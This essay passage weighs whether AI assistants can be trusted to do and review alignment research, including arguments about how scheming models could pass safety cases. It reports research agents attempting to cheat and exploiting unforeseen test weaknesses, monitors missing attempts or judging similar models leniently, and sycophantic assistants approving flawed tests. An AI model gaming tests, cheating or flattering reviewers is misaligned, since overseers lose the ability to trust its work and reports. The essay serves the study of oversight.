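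Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, are less hopeful. Their concern doesn't depend on AI agents scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The argument has four main steps:

1. Researchers can't safely let a dangerous model loose to see what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models.
2. It takes judgment to decide what these results mean for the real system, and human judgment about this is systematically flawed.
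3. Agents that learn from human judgments will therefore make mistakes that human reviewers tend to overlook.
4. A developer could combine many such results into a convincing case that a dangerous model is safe, and discover the mistake only after releasing it.

Because of the third step, work that looks better may be no safer. Suppose a colleague's draft contains ten errors, four of which reviewers would overlook. An assistant trained to satisfy reviewers avoids most of the errors they would notice, so its draft contains only five, including the same four they would overlook. Reviewers find six errors in the colleague's draft and one in the assistant's, so they will probably trust the assistant more, even though four errors remain in each draft.

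For the fourth step, Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all suggest a new model isn't scheming but share an assumption about how models behave. Suppose a safe model would look safe in every paper, while a scheming one would have a 30 percent chance of looking safe in each. If the papers are independent, someone who began with even odds should put the chance of scheming at about 1 in 170,000. But suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the shared assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming model would look safe in all ten. The chance of scheming is then about 1 in 21, and adding any number of papers with the same assumption would barely lower it.

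All ten papers could be free of mistakes and flawed methods, and it would still be wrong to treat them as ten separate pieces of evidence. An assistant that reviewed the papers one at a time would have no chance to notice this error.

Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to fit different kinds of evidence together. The disagreement is over how much of the difficult judgment people can postpone until automated experiments have produced better ways to check it. Bowkis and colleagues think some of that judgment is needed early, even in routine work. For instance, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for.

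Wen and colleagues' project supports both sides. Experiments exposed methods that didn't transfer, as Carlsmith would expect, but the agents also exploited weaknesses that the tests' designers hadn't foreseen, and they may have exploited others that nobody noticed.

The claim that AI-generated alignment research will contain more hidden errors than human research is still a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues make it partly because agents may make mistakes no person would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. People may find such mistakes hard to spot. But if assistants and people make different mistakes, an assistant may also notice errors in human work that human reviewers miss.

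### When the adviser is also the subject

In a later project, Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy. Claude's methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. On deception they closed 85 percent on average, whereas proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20 percent. But Claude could try a method, see the result and improve it, while the researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals.

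Claude was also one of the subjects. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of its safety gap in 60 hours, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Opus 4.8 also checked about 1,600 transcripts from the research agents for cheating and found attempts in 39.

Nobody knows how many attempts the monitor missed. If its detection rate was 60 percent, there were about 65. Anthropic could measure the rate by inserting transcripts with known cheating, much as other researchers plant errors in papers. Adding a monitor from another developer would also help, because models tend to judge similar models leniently. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because Opus 4.8's attempts at misbehaviour still tend to show in its written reasoning, but it warns that this may not be true of future models.

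When a researcher reads a colleague's paper, she also relies on what she knows about the colleague. Carlsmith points out that people usually have good evidence that a human researcher is trying to do good work, and less evidence of this for an AI. In alignment research, whether the AI is trying to do good work may be the question under study. If a researcher asks a sycophantic assistant whether a new test for sycophancy is sound, the assistant may approve the test because it is sycophantic.

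The risk depends on whether the researcher can check the assistant's answer. If the assistant says that a line of code contains a bug, she can run the code, so it makes little difference whether the assistant is sycophantic. She has no comparable way to check a claim that a test captures everything people mean by sycophancy.

An assistant might also favour the methods of the company that trained it. Human employees have a similar conflict of interest, since their employer pays them and may want its method to succeed. None of these projects tested assistants for this bias, but doing so would take little effort. Researchers could ask assistants from several developers to criticise the same method, and vary the company named as its source.

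For alignment researchers, consulting the systems they study also has an advantage. Before consulting an assistant, a researcher can give it a hundred flawed alignment arguments and count how many flaws it finds, which would be impractical with a colleague.

### Few researchers and few models

Carlsmith describes alignment as a young field with few experts and few examples of good work. Such a field could quickly lose its variety if everyone consults the same assistant. In Anthropic's project, 98 percent of Claude's proposals for reducing sycophancy used a single published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Wen and colleagues' agents also settled on a few approaches when they started with the same instructions. When each agent started with a different vague suggestion, such as looking inside the model or reweighting the data, they kept exploring different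 approaches and made faster progress.

These suggestions came from people. If the researchers had all overlooked an approach, the nine agents would have been less likely to explore it.

A small field may still lose less independent checking than a large one when its researchers share an assistant, because it has less to begin with. In the earlier illustration with ten teams, switching from independent colleagues to a shared assistant raised the chance that everyone misses a shared error from about 0.01 percent to 16 percent. With only three teams, the chance would rise to the same 16 percent from 6.4 percent, or from 13 percent if the colleagues' misses have a correlation of 0.2.

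If the three teams consult both colleagues and the assistant, and the assistant's misses are unrelated to the colleagues', only about 2 percent of shared errors go uncaught. Adding an assistant helps a field with few reviewers a lot, but replacing the reviewers with an assistant doesn't help it catch errors that all the teams share. Alignment researchers share some assumptions, as Bowkis and colleagues note, but they disagree about which existing work is good, so their misses are probably far from perfectly correlated.

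The best argument for using assistants as reviewers in alignment research is that many drafts probably get little criticism from anyone, because the field has, as Wen and colleagues write, far more promising directions than people to pursue them. Some evidence of what extra review can add comes from software. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports an Anthropic analysis which found that an automated Claude reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website. Skilled engineers had missed all of those bugs. The analysis looked back at known bugs, so it doesn't show how many false alarms engineers would have had to sort through.

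### The price of a missed mistake

According to Carlsmith, if a mistake ruins an attempt to make a model more capable, the developer loses time and money but can try again. But a mistake that makes a dangerous model look safe may lead the developer to release it, and there may be no second chance. Other sciences often correct their errors through later experiments, but that works only if the errors don't do irreparable harm in the meantime.

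Most mistakes in alignment research do little harm. When the agents' method failed to improve Claude Sonnet 4, nobody was hurt. A flawed paper about sycophancy may waste a few months of other people's work, as a flawed paper about memory would. A mistake could do much more harm when a developer uses the result to decide whether to release a model or give it more autonomy.

High stakes make each additional independent check more valuable, even though they don't make errors more common or assistants worse at finding them. An outside review that takes a week and has a 2 percent chance of finding a serious fault is not worth doing for most papers, but it is for the main argument that a powerful model is safe.

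Early success could make people less willing to arrange such reviews. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI may go well at first and make people complacent, although they are already poor at catching errors in models' output. If an assistant has found real bugs in fifty experiments, a team may also trust its approval of the safety argument, even though finding bugs is weak evidence that it can judge such an argument well.

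Reviewers are scarce, so it matters what they look at. An assistant can rerun the experiments and recalculate the statistics before anyone else sees the work. If the team can then get two hours from a researcher who doubts its whole approach, she could ask which assumption all the reassuring results share, and what a dangerous model would have to be like to produce the same results. That is probably a better use of her time than reading code.
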